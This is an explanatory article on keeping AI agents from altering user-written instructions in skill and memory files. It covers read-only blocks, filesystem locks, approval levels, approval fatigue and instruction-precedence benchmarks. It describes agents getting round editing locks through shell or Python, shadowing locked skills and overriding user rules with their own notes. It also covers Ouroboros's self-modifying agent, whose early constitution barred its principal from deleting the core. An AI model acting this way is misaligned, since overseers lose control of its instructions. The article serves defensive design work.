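Nous Research suggests that users who want to freeze a skill's content edit the file directly in a text editor, but this doesn't stop the agent from changing the file afterwards. The company gives more useful advice about shared skill folders. It warns that Hermes can change files in any folder it can write to, and recommends filesystem permissions for skills that must stay read-only.

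Hermes also protects text by limiting what its tools can do. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the memory tool once had a `replace` operation that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it to change one phrase and erased the other facts in the entry, so the company removed it in favour of patches. This prevents some accidents, but the agent can still patch or remove any entry.

### Read-only blocks and stores

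Letta makes a platform for agents with long-term memory. Its *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes that memory as a set of blocks, labelled sections of text that always appear in the agent's prompt. The agent can rewrite a block by default, but a developer can prevent this by setting the `read_only` field. *Shared memory*, also from Letta, recommends this setting for policies and explains that the memory tools then can't modify the block. Those tools could otherwise insert text, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block, so the setting protects the wording, which a Hermes pin doesn't.

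The flag covers the entire block, so the month-end rule and the test command would need separate blocks for the agent to be able to correct the command. Letta notes that the flag also can't be on for some agents and off for others that share the block.

The read-only flag stops agents from editing a block, but it doesn't stop developers or their scripts. Anyone with access to Letta's programming interface (API) can replace the block's text or delete the block. Letta's *Blocks* lists `read_only` as an ordinary field in an update request, so anyone with that access can also turn the flag off. If a nightly script overwrote a read-only block with company policy, it would erase any rule that someone had added there by hand.

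According to Letta's *MemFS*, all Letta agents now store memory as files in a git repository and edit them with ordinary file tools. A check inside the memory tools wouldn't cover those edits. *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a skill supplied with Letta's coding agent in spring 2026, describes a replacement check. Before each commit, a program rejects any change to a file marked read-only, or to the mark itself, and the server would reject such a change too. The server's check matters more because git lets users skip checks that run before a commit. The MemFS page doesn't mention read-only files, so a developer who relies on the flag should test that it still works.

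Anthropic's Managed Agents service enforces its read-only lock in the filesystem. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a developer can attach up to eight memory stores, or collections of text documents, when a session starts. Each store appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. If the developer has made a store read-only, the filesystem rejects every write to that folder, whether from an editing tool or a shell command.

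Access is set for each session, so one agent can have read-only access to a store that another can edit. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside writable stores for individual users. Access is read-write by default, so a developer who forgets to make the shared store read-only for one session lets that agent change text that all the others read.

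On a customer's own servers, the agent works with a synchronised copy of the store instead of a live folder. Anthropic describes the read-only check as a property of the live folder, so these customers should test whether the check also protects the copy.

### Requests in the prompt

A user can write "never edit this file" in the prompt. The model will probably comply, but if it doesn't, nothing stops the edit. When ordinary software enforces a lock or read-only flag, the model can still request the edit, but the software blocks it regardless of the model's reasons.

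Gumloop, a platform for building AI agents, offered both kinds of protection in April 2026. *Skills Don't Have Version History* describes a switch that stops an agent from creating, changing or deleting any skill. A user who wants to protect only some skills has to ask the agent in the system prompt not to change them. Gumloop suggests describing those skills as "locked", but acknowledges that the platform doesn't enforce this. The company says the request "works reliably in practice" but gives no figures. The agent in the inbox experiment sometimes broke an instruction that the user had just repeated, so requests to protect skills probably fail sometimes too.

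In Claude Code, Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who need to block an action to settings and hooks. A deny rule in the settings blocks a tool or certain uses of it, and Anthropic says these rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call, which the hook can then block. A hook could refuse all edits to the release skill, or only those that would change the month-end rule, which is more precise than locking the whole file. It could also enforce the rule itself by checking the date and refusing the deployment command on the last working day of the month. Hooks can enforce only rules that a program can check, so they couldn't enforce "be tactful with contributors".

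| Protection | Text it covers | Changes it blocks | What enforces it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta read-only block | One whole block, for every agent that shares it | All edits through the memory tools | The memory tools | Anyone with API access |
| Managed Agents read-only store | Every document in the store, for one session | All writes from the sandbox | The filesystem | A developer, by starting a session with write access |
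| Hermes pin | One skill | Deletion and archiving, but not edits or full rewrites | The curator and `skill_manage` | The user, and probably an agent with a terminal |
| Gumloop editing switch (April 2026) | Every skill on one agent | Creation, edits and deletion | The platform | Whoever configures the agent |
| Claude Code deny rule | The files or commands it names | The tool calls it names | Claude Code | Whoever controls the settings |
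| Request in the prompt | Whatever it names | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

### Other ways to write to the same file

When an editing tool has a lock, the check is part of that tool's code. The file is an ordinary file on disk, so another program can write to it without running the check. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Claude Code can reach a user's files through built-in tools such as Edit and Write, which run inside it, or through the Bash tool, which starts separate programs such as Python and git. A short Python script could change "Never deploy" to "Avoid deploying" without calling the editing tool.

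An agent can change a protected file without trying to evade the lock, for example by running a formatting program over the whole folder or using git to restore an older version of the project.

Claude Code restricts shell commands and its built-in file tools in different ways. Its sandbox limits what shell commands, and any programs they start, can reach. Anthropic explains that the operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on which program the agent uses. It also notes that the sandbox is off by default and doesn't cover the built-in file tools, which follow permission rules instead. A user who wants to lock a file therefore has to block both routes.

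File permissions can cover both, because the operating system checks every write, but they are easy to set up badly. If the agent runs under the account that owns the file, it can make the file writable again. On Linux and macOS, an agent that can write to the folder can usually also delete a read-only file and create a new one in its place. The file and its folder should therefore belong to a different account, or sit on a read-only mount like the one in Managed Agents.

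### What a lock leaves open

Even a lock without gaps protects only the text of the instructions. The agent can read the month-end rule and deploy anyway, or save a note elsewhere that contradicts it.

The agent may also stop reading the locked text. When two skills have the same name, Hermes uses the one in its own skills folder instead of the one in a shared external folder. A company could keep its release skill in a shared folder that the agent can't write to, but a new skill with the same name in Hermes's folder would hide it. Hermes logs a warning when this happens, which helps only if somebody reads the log. In Claude Code, an organisation can install a CLAUDE.md file that individual developers can't exclude, but a session started with CLAUDE.md loading turned off doesn't load that file either.

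Managed Agents has a maintenance process called dreaming that can have a similar effect. It consolidates a memory store into a new one and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic suggests switching sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the old one. If the original included the month-end rule, the agents would then rely on the new store's version, in which the rule may have been changed or dropped. Keeping user-written instructions in a separate store that isn't consolidated would be safer.

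A lock also preserves mistakes. If the accounts department started closing its books on the first working day of the month, the lock would keep the old rule in place, but it wouldn't determine whether the agent should follow the rule, stop or ask. Nous Research lets agents edit pinned skills so that they can add what they learn about pitfalls. This works well for a test command, which the agent can check by running it, but poorly for the month-end rule. Since most of these locks cover a whole file, block or store, the practical solution is to put the few lines that need protection in their own file and leave the rest editable.

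### Backups and version history

Saving an earlier version of the instructions is a weaker guarantee than locking them because it doesn't prevent the agent from changing them. The agent follows the altered text until somebody notices, and restoring the file doesn't undo a deployment that has already interrupted the accounts department's work.

In April 2026, Gumloop's skills lacked even this protection. When an agent updated a skill, the platform deleted the old files and kept no record of the changes. Users could reliably restore a skill only if they had downloaded a copy beforehand. Within the same conversation, they could also ask the agent to reconstruct the old text, but Gumloop described this as "best-effort, not guaranteed".

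Hermes offers two ways to reverse changes. Its ledger stores the contents of the affected files before each change, so a user can undo a single edit or recover a skill that the agent deleted. Hermes also takes snapshots of the whole skills folder. In May, it took one before every real curator pass and kept the last five. It now takes one only before a consolidation pass and keeps two.

Keeping two snapshots may not be enough to recover a rule that matters once a month. Suppose the user has put the release skill under the curator's control and turned on consolidation, which runs every Monday. On 4 January 2027, consolidation drops the month-end rule. The user finds out on Friday 29 January, when the agent deploys. By then, newer snapshots have replaced the one that contained the rule. Under the May settings, that snapshot would still exist.

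The ledger would probably still have the old file, but users can turn the ledger off, and Hermes drops the oldest entries if the ledger grows beyond 5 MB and can't be compacted enough. Undoing the edit would also return the whole file to its state on 4 January, which would bring back a test command that the agent has since corrected. Copying the missing line back by hand avoids this.

A version history therefore has to keep old text for longer than the time between uses of an instruction. Managed Agents keeps each version of a document for 30 days, and recent versions for as long as the document exists. That may be too short for a rule about an annual audit if the document changes often or the agent deletes it. Anthropic advises developers to export versions they want to keep longer. Managed Agents has no restore command, so a developer has to retrieve the old text and write it back.

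Letta commits every memory edit to git, which gives users a full history to search. For agents that run only on the user's machine, the user also has to back up the repository, preferably somewhere the agent can't write.

Software could shorten the delay by comparing the protected lines with an approved copy before each session. In the January example, this check would have reported the missing rule at the first session after the consolidation pass, more than three weeks before the deployment.

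## Levels of editability and approval of changes

Text is either locked or open to the agent's changes. Moving the month-end rule into its own locked file protects that rule, but neither setting suits some of the release skill, because the agent sometimes has good reason to change it and the user would still want to see the change first.

### Four levels

A level of editability is a class of text with its own rule on who may change it and who must approve the change. Four levels cover most of what a skill file contains.

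| Level | What the agent may do | Example from the release skill |
|---|---|---|
| User only | Report a problem, but not submit a change | "Never deploy on the last working day of the month" |
| Proposal | Draft a change, which takes effect if the user approves it | "Run the tests before tagging" and "Skip staging if the tests pass" |
| Notice | Make the change and show the user the old and new text | The name of the test command |
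| Free | Make the change without telling anyone | A record of how long staging took |

User-written text starts at the proposal level, and the user can raise any line to the top level, user-only. The month-end rule belongs at the top level because the engineer who approves edits to the release skill may not know that the accounts department needs the rule, and could easily approve a plausible proposal to delete it. At the user-only level, the agent can still report that the rule is causing trouble, but a person has to edit the file.

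Line 1 contains both a decision and a fact. The user decided that tests come before tagging, while the agent can check the name of the command by running it. A command that runs only half the tests would also pass this check, so the user should get a notice.

Line 3 changes what is allowed once the user's tests pass, so the agent should send it to the user as a proposal, even though the agent wrote the line and could edit it freely if only authorship mattered. The agent may still freely record how long staging took and the results.

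The list that assigns the levels also has to be editable only by the user, or the agent could move a line to a less protected level and then edit it. Some edits change more than the text. In *EvoAgent*, for example, a skill can name plugins that the software loads with it, so changing one line can give the agent different tools. Each edit should be reviewed according to the deepest of Tallam's layers that it changes.

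EvoAgent sets different edit permissions for different kinds of text. Its agent cannot change the description of its character, and it can propose changes to skills but not make them itself. It writes directly to long-term memory. It also adds facts the user stated to the user's profile, but it needs confirmation before applying corrections it infers from repeated conversations.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also proposes that a skill's text stay fixed for the whole session once an agent loads it. Any attempt to edit it goes to a person, and a log records the decision even if the person refuses. An approved version needs fresh verification before the next session, so an agent can't rewrite a skill during the task that the skill governs.

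### The right to instruct and the right to amend

People can also change an instruction by talking to the agent. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that someone who may direct a task isn't necessarily allowed to amend, suspend or revoke it. In the invented company, any developer might be allowed to say "Publish version 4.2", but that doesn't entitle them to suspend the month-end rule ("ignore it today"), amend it ("make it the last two working days") or revoke it ("we don't need that any more"). The company might let the head of accounts suspend the rule but require the user's agreement to amend or revoke it.

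Reynolds adds that some changes may need a second approval or a specified release event. The month-end rule could include a release event, such as a message from accounts that the books are closed. The agent could then deploy that evening without anyone suspending the rule.

A rule's suspension is easy to overlook because it changes no text. If a developer tells the agent to ignore a rule for today and the agent agrees, a comparison of file versions will show the rule intact. The software should record who suspended the rule and until when.

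Reynolds draws these distinctions as part of a framework for testing models, but its 18 trial items don't measure how well models observe them. The items give each source a single authority rank, and Reynolds acknowledges that such a rank can't represent an additional approval or a permission that holds only at certain times. Software that stores only one "owner" for each line would have the same problem.

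### Small edits that change the meaning

The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning of user-written text. Having the agent ask only about major edits would be convenient, but it can't reliably identify them by word count.

| Edit | New wording | What the agent could now do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Never deploy on the last day of the month" | Deploy on Friday 29 January 2027, because that month ends on a Sunday |
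| Narrowing | "Never deploy a new version on the last working day of the month" | Put a small fix live that day |
| Adding an exception | "Never deploy on the last working day of the month unless the tests pass" | Deploy at every month-end, because line 1 already requires passing tests |

The first edit removes a single word, and an agent could make it in good faith while shortening the file. The third edit cancels the rule while leaving all the user's words in place.

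Reynolds lists "not", "unless", "only if", "may", "must", "should" and "except" as words that change what counts as compliance. In one pair of trial items, a model is told not to output the word BLUE unless instructed to in the next sentence. That sentence is a request for GREEN in one item and for BLUE in the other, so the correct responses differ even though the prohibition is identical. A rule with an exception therefore depends on whatever satisfies the exception's condition. In the release skill, that would be a test suite that the agent may be able to edit.

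Software can safely allow changes to a sentence's spacing, since it can check that the words are the same. Any other edit to a line at the proposal level should go to the user for approval.

### EvoAgent's procedure

EvoAgent is an assistant for companies that trade abroad. Its current open-source release handles a change to a skill in five steps, each of which prevents a different failure.

1. The agent submits a proposal. Its skill tool can read skills and propose changes but has no command for writing them, so the agent can't use the tool to make an unapproved edit.
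2. The server checks the proposal and stores it. It rejects file paths that lead outside the skill's folder, for example, which prevents a proposal from overwriting unrelated files.
3. The user sees every file that the proposal would write. A skill can include reference files, and an innocent change to the main file could otherwise hide a harmful change to one of them.
4. When the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy and ignores any text sent with the confirmation. The user can't approve one version and get another.
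5. The server refuses the update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed it. An old proposal therefore can't erase a newer edit.

The last step matters most when a proposal replaces a whole file. Suppose the agent proposes a new version of the release skill on Monday to correct the test command. On Tuesday the user extends the month-end rule to the first working day of the month. On Wednesday the user confirms Monday's proposal, forgetting that it contains the old rule. Without the last step, the server would silently undo Tuesday's edit.

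In an earlier release, only the front end (the part of the program that the user sees) enforced confirmation, so a program that contacted the server directly could presumably have skipped it. The current release also keeps one previous version of each skill, which lets the user undo a mistake if they notice it right away. A second approved change, however, would replace the only good copy.

EvoAgent's developers wrote 55 automated tests of this procedure, and all pass. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, even if another program changes the skill during confirmation, but they can't show whether users read what they confirm. The developers haven't measured whether the procedure leads to better skills. The procedure covers only changes made through the skill tool, so a file that the agent can reach through a terminal would still need a software lock.

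### Ouroboros and its protected core

Ouroboros is a coding agent that may rewrite its source code, its prompts and a profile of its identity, though it may not delete the profile (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026). The software always loads a "constitution" of numbered principles, and the agent may not delete or demote the first five. These cover agency, continuity, fixing the causes of errors, review of self-modification, and self-creation.

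The owner chooses one of three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the agent's own code repository. "Advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent. "Pro" also allows edits to protected files, subject to review.

Before a change takes effect, ordinary software runs basic checks and computes a fingerprint of the edited text, a short code that changes if the text does. A panel of AI models then compares the change with the constitution. If too few reviewers respond, the software can't record a clean pass. After the review, the software computes the fingerprint again and cancels the change if the two fingerprints differ. Like EvoAgent's stored proposal, this stops the agent from altering a change once the panel has seen it.

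Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and 90.69% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. Both were the best results reported at the time. The benchmarks ran on frozen copies of the agent, with self-revision switched off in at least four of the five, so the scores show that the agent is capable but do not test its safeguards.

The evidence on review comes from Hope, a copy of Ouroboros that had been running for 161 days by August 2026. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and 1,085 self-modification commits. Reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case of the agent resisting a shutdown.

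The panel doesn't approve every edit, but its block rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked edits were harmful or how many harmful edits got through. The evidence also comes from a single agent, Hope, with no comparison group. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

### Who wrote the core

A protected core is the user's own only to the extent that the user worded it. Razzhigaev created Ouroboros, but the agent wrote 94.2% of Hope's commits, so knowing who created the software isn't enough to establish who worded each principle. According to the README of an early version, *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, 2026), several AI models looked for loopholes in the constitution in February. One of the resulting changes was a rule that no command could delete the identity core, even a command from the "creator", who in that version is the first person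 to message the agent, normally whoever is running it.

That person is the agent's principal, and the rule purported to take away their right to withdraw part of the agent's instructions, although they could still stop the program or edit the files by hand. The August constitution is better here because it gives priority to the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. An operator who has read the core and agreed to it can reasonably adopt it, but one who installs the software without reading the core is protecting instructions that someone else wrote.

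A ban on deletion also allows other changes. The February list had nine principles. By August, the protected core included two that weren't on it, one about fixing causes instead of symptoms and one about reviewing changes. Both may be improvements, but a user who wanted to keep particular wording unchanged would need a stricter rule.

### Whether models can approve for the principal

Reviewing models can check whether an edit contradicts another line, breaks a test or weakens a prohibition, but they can't tell from the file whether the accounts department still closes its books on the last working day of the month. Adding more models doesn't supply that fact. In the rewriting experiments, most of the content that one model would not have written was also missing from another model's attempts.

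*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that normally needs a person's approval for any new scoring program it proposes. In autonomous mode, three checks replace the person: the system tests the program on cases with known answers, another model tries to cheat it, and an independent check repeats the final result without access to the first result. Even so, two scoring programs that the operator had written remained open to cheating for a full round before anyone fixed them. Conditions for model review are more favourable here than for user-written instructions, because a proposal to drop the month-end rule has no known answer to check against unless the user supplies one.

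Models are better suited to rejecting changes than to approving them. If a model wrongly blocks an edit to the month-end rule, the old text stays in force and the user can overrule the model, but if it wrongly approves one, the agent loses an instruction the user still wanted. A principal may knowingly let a model approve certain edits, but that amounts to moving those lines to the notice or free level. Users don't always get to make this choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that often the only alternative to approving actions by hand is a model reviewer that users have little or no control over.

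### Approval fatigue

The main objection to asking the user to approve changes is that people approve things without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and describes how people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. If that happens with skill edits, EvoAgent's procedure would apply text that nobody has read and the record would show it as the user's own.

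Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

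The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a product change. In auto mode, a model rather than the user checks each action, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that models are better than inattentive people at spotting obvious danger. But an edit that allows small fixes at month-end doesn't look dangerous, so we can't infer much from this result about how well a model would protect the user's rules.

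Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information to judge the action. A user who has approved every recent proposal may therefore just be tired, so an agent should never lower a line's level because of those approvals.

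### Fewer requests, readable changes and batches

The four levels reduce the number of approval requests, since most of what an agent revises is its own notes. This helps, but asking less often would not have been enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

What people are shown probably matters more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they read them more carefully, but either way they are exercising judgement. A proposed change to a user's own rule is more like a plan than a shell command, because the user can understand it and has a view on it.

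*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the way a request is presented affects whether people approve it. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

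| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

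Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The combined statement may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 points better than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best format, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which makes it harder to stay alert.

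For the release skill, this suggests showing the user's line, the proposed line and a case where the two lead to different actions. The software could find that case by running the month-end test with both versions. For the narrower rule in the table of edits, it might report, "On Friday 29 January, the agent would hold a typo fix under the old text but deploy it under the new text." A test result is safer than the agent's own explanation because, as Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, agents might subtly nudge users towards approval.

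Changing a skill means editing a file, so a comparison of the old and new text is easy to produce. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts such comparisons among the most informative ways to present an approval request. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a single-line command.

Batches reduce interruptions, but a long list can bring back the fatigue that batching was meant to prevent. A harmful edit can also go unnoticed among useful ones, as it can when SkillOpt scores several edits together. The user should therefore be able to accept or reject each edit separately. Changes to user-written lines should come first, without an "approve all" button. If the user doesn't answer, the proposal should expire and the old text should stay.

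A busy person may still approve the proposal without reading it. The user-only level is the best protection for a line like the month-end rule, because the user can't change it with a click. They have to find the sentence and write a new one, so they will probably have read it.

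## Which text wins when instructions conflict

Locks and levels of editability determine who may change a text, but not which text the agent follows when two conflict. Suppose the user has locked the month-end rule. On Friday 30 October 2026, after checking with the accounts department, the user lets the agent put one typo fix live. The agent then saves a note in a file it may edit freely: "Typo fixes can go live at month-end." When a developer asks for another typo fix on Friday 29 January 2027, the locked file is unchanged, but both texts are in the model's context.

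A precedence rule determines which of two conflicting instructions the agent follows. The agent may write notes without asking anyone, but this write access gives the notes no authority over the user's rules.

### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of text by trust, and a model is trained to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed one because models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from users or strangers. An email assistant might therefore obey a message in the inbox that told it to forward every email to the sender. The proposed hierarchy put system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs.

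The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

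OpenAI later wrote a longer ordering into its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had six levels:

1. Root: rules that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that context can override.
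6. No authority: the model's own messages, tool outputs and quoted text.

The model should ignore instructions at the last level unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later message wins. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives the example that a user's request for a roast should generally outrank the default against abuse.

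OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and adds guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This suggests that a memory counts more as evidence of the user's wishes than as an order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Both describe intended behaviour, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully match the document.

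### Where an agent's notes rank

Neither the 2024 hierarchy nor the October 2025 Model Spec has a level for notes an agent saved in an earlier session. A note's rank depends on the kind of message it is later loaded in.

| How the text reaches the model | Rank in the 2024 hierarchy | Level in the October 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime adds it to the developer's instructions | First | Developer |
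| The runtime adds it to a user message | Second | User |
| It appears in the agent's earlier replies | Third | No authority |
| The agent opens the file with a tool | Last | No authority |

The same is true of the user's release skill. If the runtime pastes the agent's notes into the developer's instructions but the model opens the skill with a tool, the agent's note "Typo fixes can go live at month-end" outranks the user's rule. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. A model that applied this strictly to all tools would ignore a skill that the user wrote.

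The developer can solve that problem by telling the agent to follow the release skill, which gives the file authority. But this gives every line in the file the same authority, including "Skip staging if the tests pass", which the agent added.

Newer training data doesn't solve this either. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IH-Challenge, a large 2026 dataset for teaching the hierarchy to frontier models, as one of several efforts that still rank text by the type of message it arrives in. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and requires a stronger preference for the better one when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists a third approach,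 instructional segment embeddings, which mark where each part of the input came from. Either of the last two methods could help a model rank the user's rule above the agent's note, but only if the software can already distinguish the two.

### Four precedence rules

The company therefore has to choose its own rule. Four simple options are to rank conflicting texts by author, date, specificity, or caution. Suppose the user added two more lines to the release skill in March 2026: "Put security fixes live the same day" and "Security fixes may go live even at month-end." That autumn, after one late release went badly, the agent saved the note "Don't deploy after 4 pm."

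| Conflict | User's text over the agent's | Newer text wins | Narrower text wins | More restrictive text wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The month-end rule and the agent's note on typo fixes, for a typo fix on 29 January | Hold | Deploy | Deploy | Hold |
| The user's same-day rule and the agent's 4 pm note, for a security fix ready at 5 pm on an ordinary day | Deploy | Hold | Unclear | Hold |
| The month-end rule and the user's exception for security fixes, for a security fix on 29 January | Tie | Deploy | Deploy | Hold |

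Letting the newest instruction win favours the agent, because it may save a note after every job, while the user might not open the file for a year. Dates can also be misleading if the software records only when a file last changed, because correcting a test command makes a two-year-old rule in the same file look new.

Ranking by date has a more basic problem. A standing instruction is supposed to limit later requests, so it would be useless if every later request overrode it. If the month-end rule reached the model in a user message, "Publish version 4.2" on 29 January would be a later message at the same level, and one could argue that it replaces the rule under the October 2025 Model Spec. OpenAI partly guards against this by telling the model to respect the intent behind instructions and, when in doubt, to assume that earlier context still applies. It would be safer to let a request lift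 a standing instruction only if the speaker clearly has the instruction in mind, as in "publish it even though it's month-end", and has the right to suspend it.

Letting the more specific instruction win works well when one person wrote both, because someone who writes a general rule and then a narrow exception wants the agent to follow both. But the agent's notes usually come from single episodes, so they tend to be narrower than the user's rules. The user approved one typo fix on one Friday, and the agent turned that into an exception for all typo fixes. If the more specific instruction wins, that exception would always override the user's rule.

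Ranking by caution protects the month-end rule even if nobody knows who wrote which instruction. It also gives the agent's own prohibitions too much power. Following the 4 pm note would leave a security hole open overnight against the user's wishes, and an agent that added a prohibition after every mishap would eventually deploy very little. In the third conflict, ranking by caution cancels an exception that the user made on purpose.

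Ranking by author resolves the first two conflicts correctly. It can't resolve the third, because the user wrote both lines, but the date and the narrower wording both favor the exception. It therefore makes sense to compare authors first and use date and specificity only between texts by the same principal. If the author is unknown or the conflict remains, the agent should ask before acting. This order requires provenance records that the agent can't alter. A company with several principals also has to decide how they rank, for example whether the head of accounts outranks the engineer who maintains the release skill.

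### Up to twelve levels of privilege

Even if the software has the right order of priority, the model has to apply it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ManyIH-Bench by putting each instruction inside a tag with a privilege number and telling the model to follow the lower-numbered one whenever two conflict. A tag can enclose any stretch of text, so software could mark the first two lines of the original release skill as the user's and the third as the agent's.

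The benchmark has 853 tasks, 427 on coding and 426 from scenarios for 46 real-world agents. In each coding task, the model writes a short Python program under twelve style instructions, some of which contradict each other. For example, one might require indents of two spaces, another four spaces and another tabs. Zhang and colleagues assigned the privilege numbers at random, so the model couldn't guess which instruction wins from the content. The program must work and follow all the winning instructions, which average six per task.

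Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of thirteen models, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and 46.8% with a second type of tag, where the higher number wins. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels. These scores date from April 2026, and later models may well do better.

The scores also understate how often models get individual instructions right, because one mistake fails the whole task. A model that got each of six instructions right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 43% of such tasks (0.87⁶).

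In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions the same but went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 points, depending on the model. Levels and conflicts increased together, so the test can't show which lowered accuracy more.

GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% with reasoning set to high. Shifting the privilege numbers by up to three without changing their order should make no difference, but when the researchers did this, the result changed between pass and fail on at least 8% of coding tasks for five of six models. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

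A release agent could manage with three levels instead of twelve: the company's rules, the user's instructions and the agent's notes. Ordinary software can also settle some conflicts before they reach the model, for example by leaving out any agent-written note about month-end deployments whenever the month-end rule applies. If the developer uses tags, the software has to add them itself and remove any already in the text, since those could be forged.

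### When memory and skills disagree

In many agents, nobody has set an order at all. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a user's stored preferences contradict a developer's skill and the model receives both as background text. The benchmark has 52 scenarios, 13 for each of four types of conflict:

| Type | Stored memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The user deploys to the old server address | All deployments go to the new address |
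| Format | The user wants one-sentence confirmations | Every action needs a report of at least 300 words |
| Procedural | Clear the cache with a manual command | Clear the cache with the full automated procedure |
| Permission | Never migrate an external database without the user's approval | Migrate the database immediately if its structure doesn't match |

The memory here represents the user's wishes, while the skill comes from a developer or employer. This reverses the release example, in which the user wrote most of the skill and the agent wrote the notes. A rule that ranks skills above memory would protect the user's wishes in the release example but override them here.

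Pandey ran each scenario three times under three conditions on three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the first condition, the skill came first, then the memory, then the task. In the second, the memory and the skill swapped places. The third kept the original order but added a sentence at the top saying that the skill "MUST take absolute and total precedence" in any conflict. Of 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 finished. A simple program determined which source the model had followed, usually from the tool call.

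With no rule for which text takes priority, neither the skill nor the user's instructions won consistently. GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill in 28% of permission conflicts, so it usually respected the user's prohibition. Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill in 97% of the same conflicts.

Order also made a difference. When the skill was moved next to the task, all three models followed it more often in factual and procedural conflicts, by 6 to 28 points. If order had no effect, all six results would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. In format conflicts, both Llama models followed the skill less often after the move, and Pandey has no explanation for this. In permission conflicts, the move hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B or Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama-3.1-8B went from following the skill 77% of the time to 95%.

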